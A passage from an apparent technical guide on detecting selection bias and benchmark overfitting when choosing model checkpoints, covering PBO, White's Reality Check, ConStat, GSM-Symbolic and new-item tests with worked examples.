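| 0 | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% | About 40% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% | About 20% |

As expected, the PBO rises when the search includes more worthless strategies and falls when there are more data or the exceptional strategy is better. But the values near 100 percent result from the rescaling. It gives each worthless strategy a ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so a strategy that gains in one half must lose as much in the other. The winner on one half is therefore almost certain to do badly on the other. Real strategies with no skill can be lucky or unlucky in both halves.

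The accuracy checks have the same limitation. Bailey and colleagues compared PBO with two benchmarks: a simulation that split each of 1,000 artificial data sets once, and a formula based on the distribution of the largest of many random values. PBO was averaged over 1,000 data sets in each case, and across the cases tested, this average differed from the formula by a mean of 2.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 9.9 points, where PBO was 24.7 percent and the formula gave 14.8 percent. PBO was too low in only one case, by 0.1 points.

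However, the simulation used the same rescaling that the formula assumes. The agreement shows that the procedure calculates the intended quantity under that assumption, but not that the quantity predicts performance on new data. These errors also describe averages over many data sets, and a single estimate can be much further off.

In a more informative example, without the rescaling, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1 percent that the true ratio was below zero. The PBO was 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected when no version is better than another. When they added a real effect to the first five trading days of each month, the best version's Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the PBO fell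 to 13 percent.

### Strategies designed by a language model

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied PBO to trading strategies that language models designed. The models built strategies from a fixed list of components, and a program tested each one on past prices and recorded the result. Gencay kept later years out of the search so that the best strategy could be tested on them.

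| Model and market | PBO | Winner's Sharpe ratio during the search period | In later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US stocks | 1% | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, US stocks | 51% | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds covering several markets | 80% | 0.37 | −0.23 |

None of the three winners performed well in later years. The search with the lowest PBO had 102 recorded strategies, most of which lost money. Its winner still ranked well among them in later years but earned only 4.7 percent over four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8 percent. This resembles the search with 20 very poor checkpoints, where the winner looks reliable because the others are so weak.

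Gencay considers the PBO of 80 percent a successful prediction, since the program calculated it from the search period alone and the chosen strategy later failed. That interpretation is doubtful because the language model's strategy was probably not the winner in many of the splits. By Gencay's description, the score matrix contains every strategy in the experiment, including standard ones added for comparison. One of these, a simple trend-following rule, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 in the search period, compared with 0.37 for the language model's strategy. The matrix also had only about 20 columns, which Gencay acknowledges makes the estimate coarse.

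Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 afterwards. Gencay reports that it passed the PBO test but gives no figure. This is expected because knowing the next day's returns helps in every block. Like the other resampling methods, PBO can't detect contamination that affects the whole benchmark.

### The Reality Check: comparing the winner with a baseline

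A high rank means little if all the candidates are bad. Teams often also want to know whether their best checkpoint improves on a baseline, such as the model before fine-tuning. Testing the winner against the baseline as if it had been the only candidate would ignore that it was selected from many. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a bootstrap test that includes all the candidates. Its null hypothesis is that none of them is better than the baseline.

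For checkpoint k, let d_k be the baseline's violation rate minus the checkpoint's, measured on the same n prompts. A positive value means that the checkpoint did better. The test statistic is the largest lead:

V = maximum over k of √n × d_k.

The team then draws n prompts with replacement, using the same draw for every checkpoint, and calculates the new leads d*_k. From these it computes

V* = maximum over k of √n × (d*_k − d_k).

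It repeats this 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the V* values that are larger than V.

Subtracting d_k centers each checkpoint's resampled leads on zero, so the resamples show how the leads would vary if every checkpoint were as good as the baseline. Taking the maximum lead in each resample then repeats the selection of the winner. Using the same draw for every checkpoint preserves the similarity between their errors, so 20 nearly identical checkpoints raise the p-value much less than 20 independent ones.

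Suppose the base model violates the policy on 30 of the 300 prompts, and the best of 20 checkpoints violates it on 20. Testing that checkpoint alone gives a p-value of about 0.07, which might encourage the team. But if the checkpoints' errors are independent and most checkpoints have about 30 violations, the Reality Check gives a p-value between 0.4 and 0.5, so a lead of ten prompts is about what luck would produce.

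In his own example, White predicted whether the US stock market would rise or fall the next day. He built a model from every combination of three out of 29 indicators, 3,654 in all, and tested them on 758 days. The best model was right 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for a baseline that used only past average returns. The best model's p-value was 0.0036 when considered alone and 0.204 with the Reality Check.

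The team can update the test as it scores more checkpoints. White's method requires storing only the current V and the V* from each resample, and replacing each value when a new checkpoint produces a larger one. Every checkpoint must use the same resampling draws. In White's example, the p-value fell whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly. Like BBC-CV, the test can't fully account for an adaptive search.

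The Reality Check treats every candidate as if it were as good as the baseline, even one that is obviously worse. A checkpoint that violates the policy on half of the prompts has no real chance of winning, but once the test centers that checkpoint's leads on zero, their noise can still produce the largest V* and raise the p-value. A team that includes many such checkpoints in the test may therefore miss a real improvement.

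Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each lead by its standard error, so that noisy candidates don't dominate the maximum. It also stops centering the leads of clearly inferior candidates on zero. A candidate is clearly inferior if its lead is below −√(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of prompts. With 300 prompts, that means at least 1.87 standard errors worse than the baseline. These candidates keep their observed disadvantage in the resamples and rarely produce the largest value. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stepwise extension by Romano and Wolf, which identifies every candidate that beats the baseline instead of testing only the best. The Python library arch has a module based on all three methods, according to its *References*.

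A small p-value from either test is evidence that at least one checkpoint is better than the baseline, but neither test corrects the winner's violation rate.

### When the blocks contain prompts

Bailey and colleagues designed PBO for time-ordered data, and White's main version of the bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive days, but prompts usually have no meaningful order. White notes that a block length of one gives the ordinary bootstrap, and that the Reality Check applies directly to a held-out data set. The suggestions for PBO below are inferences from how the method works.

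The team can ignore the prompts' original order and assign them to blocks at random, or skip the blocks and draw several thousand random halves. It should still keep different versions of the same request together, for both PBO and the Reality Check.

Random blocks test whether the choice would hold for other prompts of the same kind. The team could instead build each block from a single topic, such as fraud or weapons. The PBO would then show whether a checkpoint chosen on some topics also ranks well on others. A value well above 50 percent could mean that checkpoints that improve on one topic get worse on another, which the team might not notice with random blocks. The two versions can give quite different values for the same score matrix, so the team should report which one it used.

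Ties are rare among investment returns but common among counts of violations. A checkpoint with a violation rate of 3 percent has only four or five violations in 150 prompts, and several of the 20 checkpoints may share the lowest count. The team should break ties for first place as its selection rule does. On the other half of the prompts, it can give tied checkpoints their average rank and count a logit of zero as half a failure. The original rule counts a logit of zero as a full failure, so if all 20 checkpoints never violated the policy, they would all have the median rank and the PBO would be 100 percent.

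Like BBC-CV's estimate, the PBO tends to be too high when the checkpoints really differ, because each simulated choice uses half as much data as the actual one. Bailey and colleagues recommend having twice as many observations as the actual choice requires. The team would therefore need 600 prompts to evaluate a choice made on 300.

Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each adaptive search in the matrix, not the intermediate steps. If the team improved one checkpoint step by step, it would then have a single column and nothing to rank it against. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing strategies by their PBO, because that would be another search that could overfit.

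## Testing the chosen model on altered items

If a long search has given the selected model an advantage on all of the benchmark's items, PBO and the Reality Check can't detect it. The model may lose that advantage when the items change slightly, but its score can also drop because the altered items are harder, so a test has to separate the two effects. For images, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) correct exactly for the effect of the alteration in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*. No such calculation exists for rewritten prompts, so tests of language models compare the selected model with other models.

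### An exact correction for altered images

The null hypothesis is that the model and the test set are statistically independent, as they would be if the developers had fixed the model before anyone sampled the test images. If the hypothesis holds, the model's error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its true error. Werpachowski and colleagues compute a second estimate from altered versions of the same images, and this estimate is also unbiased under the hypothesis. A difference between the two estimates that is too large to be due to chance is evidence that the model depends on the test images.

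The altered images are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In one case, shifting a photograph of a weighing machine by five pixels sideways and five vertically makes a network label it a toaster. The rule for altering images has to meet three conditions:

- The correct label stays the same.
- Images that the model already gets wrong stay as they are.
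- An altered image is as likely to occur in the source as the original.

Werpachowski and colleagues allow shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, which gives every image 120 neighbors. For each image that the model classifies correctly, a program searches for misclassified neighbors and, if it finds any, replaces the image with the one on which the model's error is most confident. The third condition is plausible for ImageNet, whose photographs don't have to be centered. It fails for benchmarks with centered images, such as CIFAR-10, so this version of the test doesn't apply to them.

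The error rate on the altered images is much too high because the program searched for errors. Importance weighting corrects this by estimating the error rate on the original images from the altered ones. It gives each altered image a weight equal to its probability before the alteration divided by its probability after. Suppose the program changes n neighbouring images into one misclassified image, which it leaves unchanged, and each neighbour was originally as likely to occur as that image. The misclassified image then occurs 1 + n times as often as before, so its weight is 1/(1 + n). With three neighbours, the weight is 1/4.

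In a small example, the source has only eight images, all equally likely. The model gets images A and B wrong, so its true error is 25 percent. The program moves three neighbours onto A and one onto B, and it finds no error near the remaining two images.

| Images in the source | Result after alteration | Weight of each error | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its three neighbours | All wrong | 1/4 | 1 |
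| B and its one neighbour | Both wrong | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two other images | Both right | | 0 |

The model now gets six of the eight images wrong, or 75 percent, but the weighted errors add up to two, which gives 25 percent again.

Suppose the test set has four images: two neighbours of A, the neighbour of B, and one of the other two. The model gets all four right, so its validation error is zero. After the alteration, the weighted errors are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 0, and the new estimate is 25 percent. The estimate rises because three images in this lucky test set are close to images the model gets wrong. In practice, the new estimate usually recovers only part of the difference.

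### The paired statistic and its threshold

For each test image, the analyst subtracts the original error, which is 0 or 1, from the weighted error after the alteration. The test statistic T is the average of these differences. In the eight-image source, A contributes 1/4 − 1 = −3/4, and its three neighbours contribute 1/4 each. B contributes −1/2 and its neighbour 1/2. The total is zero, so T averages zero when the test set is independent of the model. If the model was selected because it happens to get these particular images right, the test set has too few of the model's errors and too many of their correctly classified neighbours, and T tends to be positive.

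With m images and a standard deviation of σ for the differences, the test rejects independence at the level δ if

|T| > σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/m) + 4.5 ln(3/δ)/m.

The 4.5 is three times the range of the differences, which lie between −1 and 1/2. The upper limit is 1/2 because at least one neighbour has moved onto any image that has become an error, so the image's weight is at most 1/2.

Taking differences image by image removes much of the noise that the two estimates share. Werpachowski and colleagues also tried a simpler test, checking whether separate confidence intervals around the two estimates overlapped, but it was much weaker.

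The threshold doesn't require T to be normally distributed, but it gives the test less power. At the 5 percent level, T has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2.0 for an ordinary two-sided test.

If the team can retrain a model several times, it can average each image's difference over the training runs before computing T. This reduces the effect of individual random seeds and tests whether the design and training procedure depend on the test set. In an artificial problem, Werpachowski and colleagues trained classifiers on half of the test set, and the classifiers did no better than guessing on new data. The test detected this overfitting reliably when the alterations were moderate, but not when they were very small or very large. At a borderline size, the p-value for a single classifier averaged 0.60, and combining 100 classifiers reduced it to 0.12.

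### Why the ImageNet result is weak evidence

Werpachowski and colleagues first applied the test to ImageNet's 1,271,167 training images. The model depended on these images because it had learned from them, and the test rejected independence with 99.9994 percent confidence when the program chose the shift with the most confident error. When the program chose random shifts, or the shortest shift that caused an error, the test did not detect the dependence even with all the training images.

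On the test images, the p-value was 0.96 for the image network VGG16 and 1 for ResNet50, which Werpachowski and colleagues trained 120 times. These results give no evidence that either network had overfitted to the test set, but Werpachowski and colleagues point out that the test may be too weak to detect it, since it also missed the overfitting to the training images in samples about as large as the test set.

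The formula for the threshold shows that the test is weak. With 1,271,167 images, a confidence of 99.9994 percent corresponds to a gap of roughly 5.3 standard errors. With 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet test set, the same gap is about one standard error, and the p-value is 1. The test would need about 400,000 images to detect this gap at the 5 percent level. Choosing between models by their test scores should usually produce a much smaller gap than training on the images directly.

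The p-values are also less reassuring than they look. The formula returns 1 for any gap of up to about 1.5 standard errors, so a p-value of 0.96 means the gap was slightly larger than that. A normal approximation would give about 0.12 for the same gap. Recht and colleagues, who collected new images, still provide better evidence against serious overfitting on ImageNet.

Even a rejection would not identify the cause. The model might depend on the test set because of selection or contamination, or the shifted images might be less typical of the source than the originals, which would violate the third condition.

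### Using reference models to correct for difficulty

Computing the weight 1/(1 + n) requires a complete list of the items that the alteration could turn into a given item, and their relative probabilities. For pixel shifts, a program can check every neighbour. But a prompt could be a rewritten version of a great many other prompts, and nobody knows how often each occurs.

Reference models offer a rougher correction. These are models that played no part in the search and, as far as anyone knows, didn't train on the benchmark. If rewriting makes the prompts harder, the reference models should do worse too. The analyst therefore calculates

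excess change = change in the selected model's error − average change in the reference models' errors.

Suppose the team rewrites its 300 prompts and scores the selected checkpoint and four reference models on both versions.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected checkpoint | 9 violations (3%) | 24 violations (8%) | +5 points |
| Reference 1 | 18 (6%) | 21 (7%) | +1 point |
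| Reference 2 | 24 (8%) | 30 (10%) | +2 points |
| Reference 3 | 30 (10%) | 39 (13%) | +3 points |
| Reference 4 | 36 (12%) | 42 (14%) | +2 points |

The selected checkpoint got worse by 5 points and the reference models by 2 on average, so the excess change is 3 points. If the checkpoint failed 18 prompts it had previously passed and passed 3 it had previously failed, its own change has a standard error of 1.5 points. Noise in the reference models' average raises the standard error of the excess change to about 1.6. The excess change is therefore slightly less than two standard errors, which makes it less conclusive than the raw change, which was more than three.

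Part of the excess may also come from a lucky score in the run used to select the model. The team can remove this part by collecting new replies to the original prompts when it collects replies to the rewritten ones.

The choice of reference models affects what the correction removes. The 19 discarded checkpoints resemble the selected one, so harder prompts should affect their scores similarly. But if they all trained on the same contaminated examples, all their scores will fall when the wording changes, and subtracting their average drop will hide the contamination. Models from other developers avoid this problem, but the rewriting may affect their scores differently for reasons unrelated to contamination. A team that has both can compare the two corrections.

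Subtracting an average also assumes that harder prompts raise every model's error by the same number of points. This is unlikely when the models vary in strength. On ImageNet, for instance, the best models lost less accuracy on the new images than the weaker ones.

### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, replace the average with a curve. They define contamination by its effect, as performance that is inflated on one benchmark and doesn't carry over to a similar one. This is broader than contamination in the usual sense, and it includes inflation caused by choosing models for their benchmark scores. Their test has five steps:

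1. Score about 20 reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the two lists of scores separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. It gives the score to expect on the original benchmark for any score on the comparison benchmark.
4. Find the expected score for the model under suspicion and subtract it from the actual score.
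5. Use the bootstrap to calculate how much of this difference could be noise.

In the paper's example, a model scores 60 percent on the comparison benchmark. The curve gives an expected score of 37 percent on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72 percent, so its score is inflated by an estimated 35 points.

The bootstrap draws new sets of items and reference models, then repeats the calculation. It supplies only the margin of error. The comparison benchmark reveals the inflation, which the earlier bootstrap of one fixed model could not detect. For example, the estimated inflation of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, was 8.25 points, with a 95 percent lower bound of 4.48. The lower bound comes from doubling the estimate and subtracting the 95th percentile of the bootstrap values, which must have been about 12.0. If resampling can raise the estimate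 by 3.8 points, the true value could plausibly be 3.8 points lower.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones by simulating models with no inflation. Comparing the two scores directly gave false alarms when the comparison benchmark was harder. Adjusting for the average and spread of the reference scores failed when the relationship between the benchmarks was curved. Not resampling the reference models made the p-values too extreme in both directions.

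They then trained two language models in various ways on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure how much the training had actually inflated the scores. The comparison benchmark was either a rephrased version of the original or a set of new questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same style. With rephrased questions, ConStat detected 89 percent of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions, it detected 98 percent of all 61 models. The next table shows four of the models trained on GSM8K questions.

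| Model and wording used in training | Score | True inflation | Estimate from rephrased questions | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original wording | 92.1% | 79.4 points | 40.4 points | 82.8 points |
| Llama-2-7B, rephrased | 64.6% | 50.4 points | −6.8 points | 55.7 points |
| Phi-2, original wording | 79.5% | 36.0 points | 15.0 points | 41.5 points |
| Phi-2, rephrased | 69.2% | 20.0 points | −4.1 points | 22.3 points |

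Testing with rephrased questions revealed at most about half of the inflation in the models trained on the original wording. It revealed none in the models trained on rephrased questions, even though the test rephrased them differently. Llama-2-7B passed this test even though its score was inflated by 50 points. A model can evidently memorize a question well enough to answer a rewritten version and still fail on a new question of the same kind.

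Dekoninck and colleagues also tested the three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024. They found no significant inflation of GSM8K scores when they used rephrased questions, but about 7 points of inflation for each model when they used new questions. They suggest that selection may be responsible, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and developers often merged existing models using settings chosen by benchmark score.

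Luck in choosing among fixed candidates is unlikely to explain a 7-point gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 75 percent has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the best score among 1,000 equally good, independent models would be about 4 points too high. Related models would gain less. An adaptive search or training on similar questions could produce a larger gap. But the lower bounds on the three estimates are only about 3 points, so luck isn't ruled out. The three models also have nearly identical scores and are probably closely related, so they don't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

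ConStat measures inflation relative to its reference models, so it will underestimate the inflation if those models are contaminated too. Dekoninck and colleagues checked each reference model against the others and found inflation in several, including Mistral-7B, which they removed from the set. Questions written by a language model are also probably easier for that model, so the test is unreliable for it.

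### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its statistics

The best-known test with altered questions is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which a program can change the names and numbers, then made 50 versions of each question to get 50 altered sets of 100. Each question still required the same reasoning, and the numbers stayed close to the original range. Most of the 25 language models they tested did better on the original 100 questions than on the typical altered set, which Mirzadeh and colleagues saw as a possible sign of contamination.

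The table gives their results for six models. The last column is the drop divided by the standard deviation of the scores on the 50 altered sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average of 50 altered sets | Standard deviation between sets | Drop | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 89% | 82.5% | 2.9 points | 6.5 points | 2.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 5.9 points | 1.7 |
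| Gemma2-27B | 92% | 88.3% | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 1.4 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 points | −1.5 points | −0.9 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score on the 50 altered sets differed from the original score, and found significant differences for most models. For Phi-3-medium, this average has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a drop of 6.5 points is 16 standard errors. But this test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions. If the original wording were just another version, its score would vary as much as the score on any one altered set. The drop would then be 2.3 standard deviations, which is noticeable but much smaller. For most of the other models in the table, the drop is within ordinary variation.

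Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, criticized the test for a similar reason. They recommended a two-sample test, which allows for noise in both scores, and the drops were not significant under that test. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede in an appendix that this result follows from the critics' assumptions. The two-sample test may be too cautious, since it does not account for the templates that the altered sets share with the original questions. Comparing the drop with the variation between sets avoids both problems if the original version is otherwise typical.

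The number of models that did worse doesn't establish overfitting, because they all answered the same questions and most would do worse if the altered questions were slightly harder. The altered questions may be harder, since they have more three-digit answers than GSM8K does, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the models they checked could handle such arithmetic. One correction is to use the other five models in the table as a reference. They dropped by 2.3 points on average, and subtracting this from Phi-3-medium's drop of 6.5 points leaves an excess drop of 4.2 points.

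*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 open-weight models with a regression that gives each question its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The paper concluded that the drops reported on GSM-Symbolic are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the altered questions, though it also identified some specific ways models fail. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about frontier models of 2026, describes the original paper as still commonly referenced. However, the figures in the table are for 2024 models, so they are poor evidence about the models teams use now.

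### What a drop on altered items can mean

A rewritten prompt still makes the same request, so rewriting can't reveal whether a checkpoint scored well because the benchmark happened to contain requests it handles well. If the winning checkpoint responds only to the request and not its wording, it will have the same 9 violations on any rewritten version, however lucky its original score was. The three leaderboard models would fit this pattern if selection caused their inflation, which appeared only when they were tested on new questions.

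A lower score on reworded items can reveal that the model was lucky with the original wordings, but memorization causes the same kind of drop without any selection. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained a tiny language model on the test questions of MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. It scored 89.7 percent on those questions, more than any leading model on the public leaderboard they used, but less than 3 percent on nine other tests.

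The two causes can combine, because choosing the checkpoint with the lowest violation rate favors whichever one has memorized the most prompts. If all the checkpoints trained on the same examples and their performance drops more than that of outside models on the rewritten prompts, memorization is the more likely explanation. If only the selected checkpoint gets worse, the original wordings may have happened to suit it, or it may have memorized more than the others.

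A drop can also come from fragility, where small changes in wording affect a model's answers even on questions it has never seen. Mirzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an irrelevant detail to each question, such as that some kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85 percent on the original 100 questions to 18 percent, and o1-preview's fell from 96 to 77. These failures matter to users, but they don't show that the original scores were lucky, because a model could fail in the same way on a benchmark that played no part in its training or selection.

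Testing a model on several rewritten versions of each prompt can help distinguish fragility from overfitting. The table shows two hypothetical checkpoints, each tested on the original 300 prompts and five rewritten sets.

| Checkpoint | Violations on the original prompts | Violations on five rewritten sets |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 22, 24, 25, 23, 26 |
| Y | 9 | 8, 27, 12, 30, 19 |

Checkpoint X does about equally badly on all the rewritten sets and much better on the original wording, which suggests that it has overfitted to that wording. Checkpoint Y's problem is fragility, since its results vary so much that 9 violations is ordinary for it.

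With 19 rewritten sets, the team can get a p-value in the same way as with 19 repeated runs. The null hypothesis is now that the original wording is interchangeable with the rewrites. The team should use a new run on the original prompts and also run the reference models on all 20 sets. If the reference models also do best on the original wording, the rewriting has probably made the prompts harder.

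The rewritten items need checking. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten random versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Errors in rewritten safety prompts can be less obvious. If the new wording makes a harmful request sound harmless, a checkpoint may answer it and the judge may pass the reply, so the violation rate falls for a reason unrelated to the checkpoint. Someone who doesn't know the checkpoints' scores should therefore confirm that each rewritten prompt is still the same request and that the same scoring rule applies.

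## Testing the chosen model on new items

Testing on rewritten prompts can't detect luck in the choice of requests, so the team also needs to compare the selected checkpoint's validation error with its error on new prompts from the same source.

### The two-sample test

The usual test divides the gap between the two error rates by its standard error. If the benchmark has n items, the new set has m, and p̂ is the share of errors in both sets together, the statistic is

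z = (error on new items − validation error) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/m)).

The null hypothesis is that both sets are random samples from the same source and that the team chose the checkpoint before seeing its score on either set. If the null hypothesis is true, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the hypothesis when z exceeds 1.645.

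Suppose the checkpoint with 9 violations in 300 prompts has 18 violations in 300 new ones. The gap is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7 points, so z is 1.77 and the p-value is 0.038. The first example of such a test treated the validation error of 3 percent as exact, and 15 violations were enough to reject. Allowing for the noise in the old score raises the threshold to 18. This lowers the power from 80 percent to about 53 percent if the checkpoint's true rate is 6 percent, but the power is still above 99 percent if the true rate is 10 percent.

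As with the earlier tests, either selection or harder prompts could cause a rejection. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the new set contains five versions of each request, the real standard error is larger than the calculated one.

### How often the test detects selection bias

In the earlier example, 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors have a true violation rate of 10 percent and are tested on a benchmark of 300 prompts. The best-scoring checkpoint has a measured rate of 6.9 percent on average, so the selection bias is 3.1 points. The table gives the chance that a one-sided 5 percent test detects this bias, using the normal approximation. Using exact counts changes these chances by about three percentage points at most.

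| New prompts | Chance of detecting the bias | 95% margin of error for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | 34% | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 49% | ±1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 64% | 0 |

With 300 new prompts, the team would miss the bias about two times in three. Even with unlimited new prompts, it would miss the bias about one time in three, because the old score stays noisy. The team would then know that the true rate is 10 percent, but the test would reject only if the old score was among the lowest 5 percent of scores that such a checkpoint can get. Each of the 20 checkpoints has a 5 percent chance of scoring that low, so the chance that the winner does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In the other 36 percent of searches, the winner's score is less than about 2.8 points below the true rate, and a checkpoint named in advance could easily have scored that low by chance.

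This limit rises with the number of independent candidates, from 23 percent for five to above 99 percent for 100. A larger benchmark would not raise it, because the bias and the noise in the old score shrink in the same proportion.

### Why an interval is more useful than a verdict

In this example, the most likely result is "no significant difference", even though the score of the best of 20 is almost always too low. With 300 prompts in each set, the gap must reach about 4 points to be significant, so teams that reported only significant gaps would overstate the bias, which averages 3.1 points.

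An interval avoids both problems. For the checkpoint with 18 violations in 300 new prompts, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is 3.3 to 8.7 percent, so the reported 3 percent is too low by 0.3 to 5.7 points. The interval accounts only for the noise in the new prompts, because the 3 percent is a known number and the team wants to know how wrong it is.

That interval excludes zero, but it doesn't prove overfitting, because chance can also shift the score of a checkpoint named in advance by a few points. To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, the team has to include the noise in the old score, which widens the interval to between −0.3 and 6.3 points. The wider interval includes zero, although the one-sided test rejected the null hypothesis, because a two-sided 95 percent interval is stricter. The team should use the first interval to correct the reported rate and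 the second when looking for a cause.

Combining the two sets would bias the estimate because of the old prompts, even though it would make the estimate more precise. In the example of 20 equally good checkpoints, the combined rate on 600 prompts would average about 8.5 percent instead of 10.

### Schmidt's test

In *Testing for Overfitting*, Schmidt (2025) proposes a test that does not need a normal approximation. It compares a model's error on its training data with its error on held-out data. Schmidt points out that adjusting a model's settings to reduce validation error gives the validation data the same role as training data, so a benchmark used for selection can replace the training data in the test.

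The null hypothesis is that the true error lies within ε/2 of the error on the data used to choose the model, where ε is a tolerance that the analyst picks. If this holds and the old and new errors still differ by more than ε, then the new error must be more than ε/2 away from the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of m independent values between 0 and 1 can stray that far, and it gives

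probability of a gap larger than ε ≤ 2e^(−ε²m/2).

With 300 new prompts, this probability falls to 5 percent when ε is 15.7 points. The checkpoint that scored 3 percent would need at least 57 violations to fail the test, and the team could then conclude that its true rate is above 10.8 percent. With an ordinary binomial calculation, 43 violations would be enough to support the same conclusion. Hoeffding's inequality requires more violations because it has to hold for every error rate, including rates near 50 percent, where the noise is greatest. To use a tolerance of 3 points, the team would need about 8,200 new prompts.

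The size of the old benchmark doesn't appear in the formula. Schmidt's hypothesis concerns the gap between this model's true error and its old score, whereas the two-sample test checks whether the old score could be due to chance. With enough new prompts, Schmidt's test therefore detects any gap larger than ε, and the 64 percent limit doesn't apply. Schmidt also bounds the average gap over repeated training on fresh data sets, a quantity closer to selection bias. By that bound, estimating the average to within 3 points with 95 percent confidence would take about 9,700 repetitions.

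Schmidt lists three possible explanations for a rejection: the new sample was unlucky, the model overfitted, or the new data come from a different distribution. The test doesn't show which one is correct, but Schmidt notes that the same kind of bound applies to any bounded quantity computed from the items. The team could therefore look for a distribution shift without using the checkpoint. If the new prompts are significantly longer than the old ones, or fewer of them are about fraud, overfitting can't explain that difference. Finding no such difference wouldn't rule out a shift, because two sets can match in length and topic and still differ in difficulty.

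### New items from the original collection

The most convincing way to get new items from the same source as the old ones is to collect them all at once and hold some back. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues had this advantage. According to Arora and Zhang, the competition organizers could supply fresh test sets with the same distribution as the data participants had been using. Any gap between scores on the two sets of data then had to come from overfitting or sampling noise, which makes the study's finding of little overfitting more convincing.

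MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, provides a similar comparison by accident. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Researchers had been publishing results on those 10,000 for 25 years when Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out how the creators had processed the original scans and reconstructed the missing 50,000.

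The table shows the error rates of seven classifiers trained on the original MNIST data. The last column is the two-sample statistic z, calculated from those rates.

| Classifier | Original 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 points | 1.3 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 points | 2.3 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 points | 2.7 |
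| LeNet5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 points | 2.3 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 points | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 points | 1.3 |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 points | 1.3 |

The reconstruction didn't cause the gaps. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the original 10,000 images, and no classifier's error rate changed by more than 0.01 points.

Every classifier did worse on the recovered digits, and four of the seven gaps are significant in a one-sided test. But the gaps are not independent evidence, because all the classifiers were tested on the same digits. If the original 10,000 happened to be slightly easy, every error rate on them would be too low, even without model selection. The gap for the nearest-neighbor method, which has little to tune, is similar in size to the others.

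The two sets also have slightly different writers. Only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau wrote about half of the original test digits. Digits by the same person resemble each other, so the original set contains less independent information than the same number of digits from different people would, and the real values of z are probably lower. Yadav and Bottou point out that these neat digits account for few of the errors, which limits the effect.

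Even if overfitting explained the gaps completely, 25 years of reuse would have lowered these error rates by less than half a percentage point. Error rates on MNIST are so low, though, that the classifiers make between 8 and 43 percent more errors on the recovered digits. A 43 percent increase would raise a violation rate of 3 percent to 4.3 percent.

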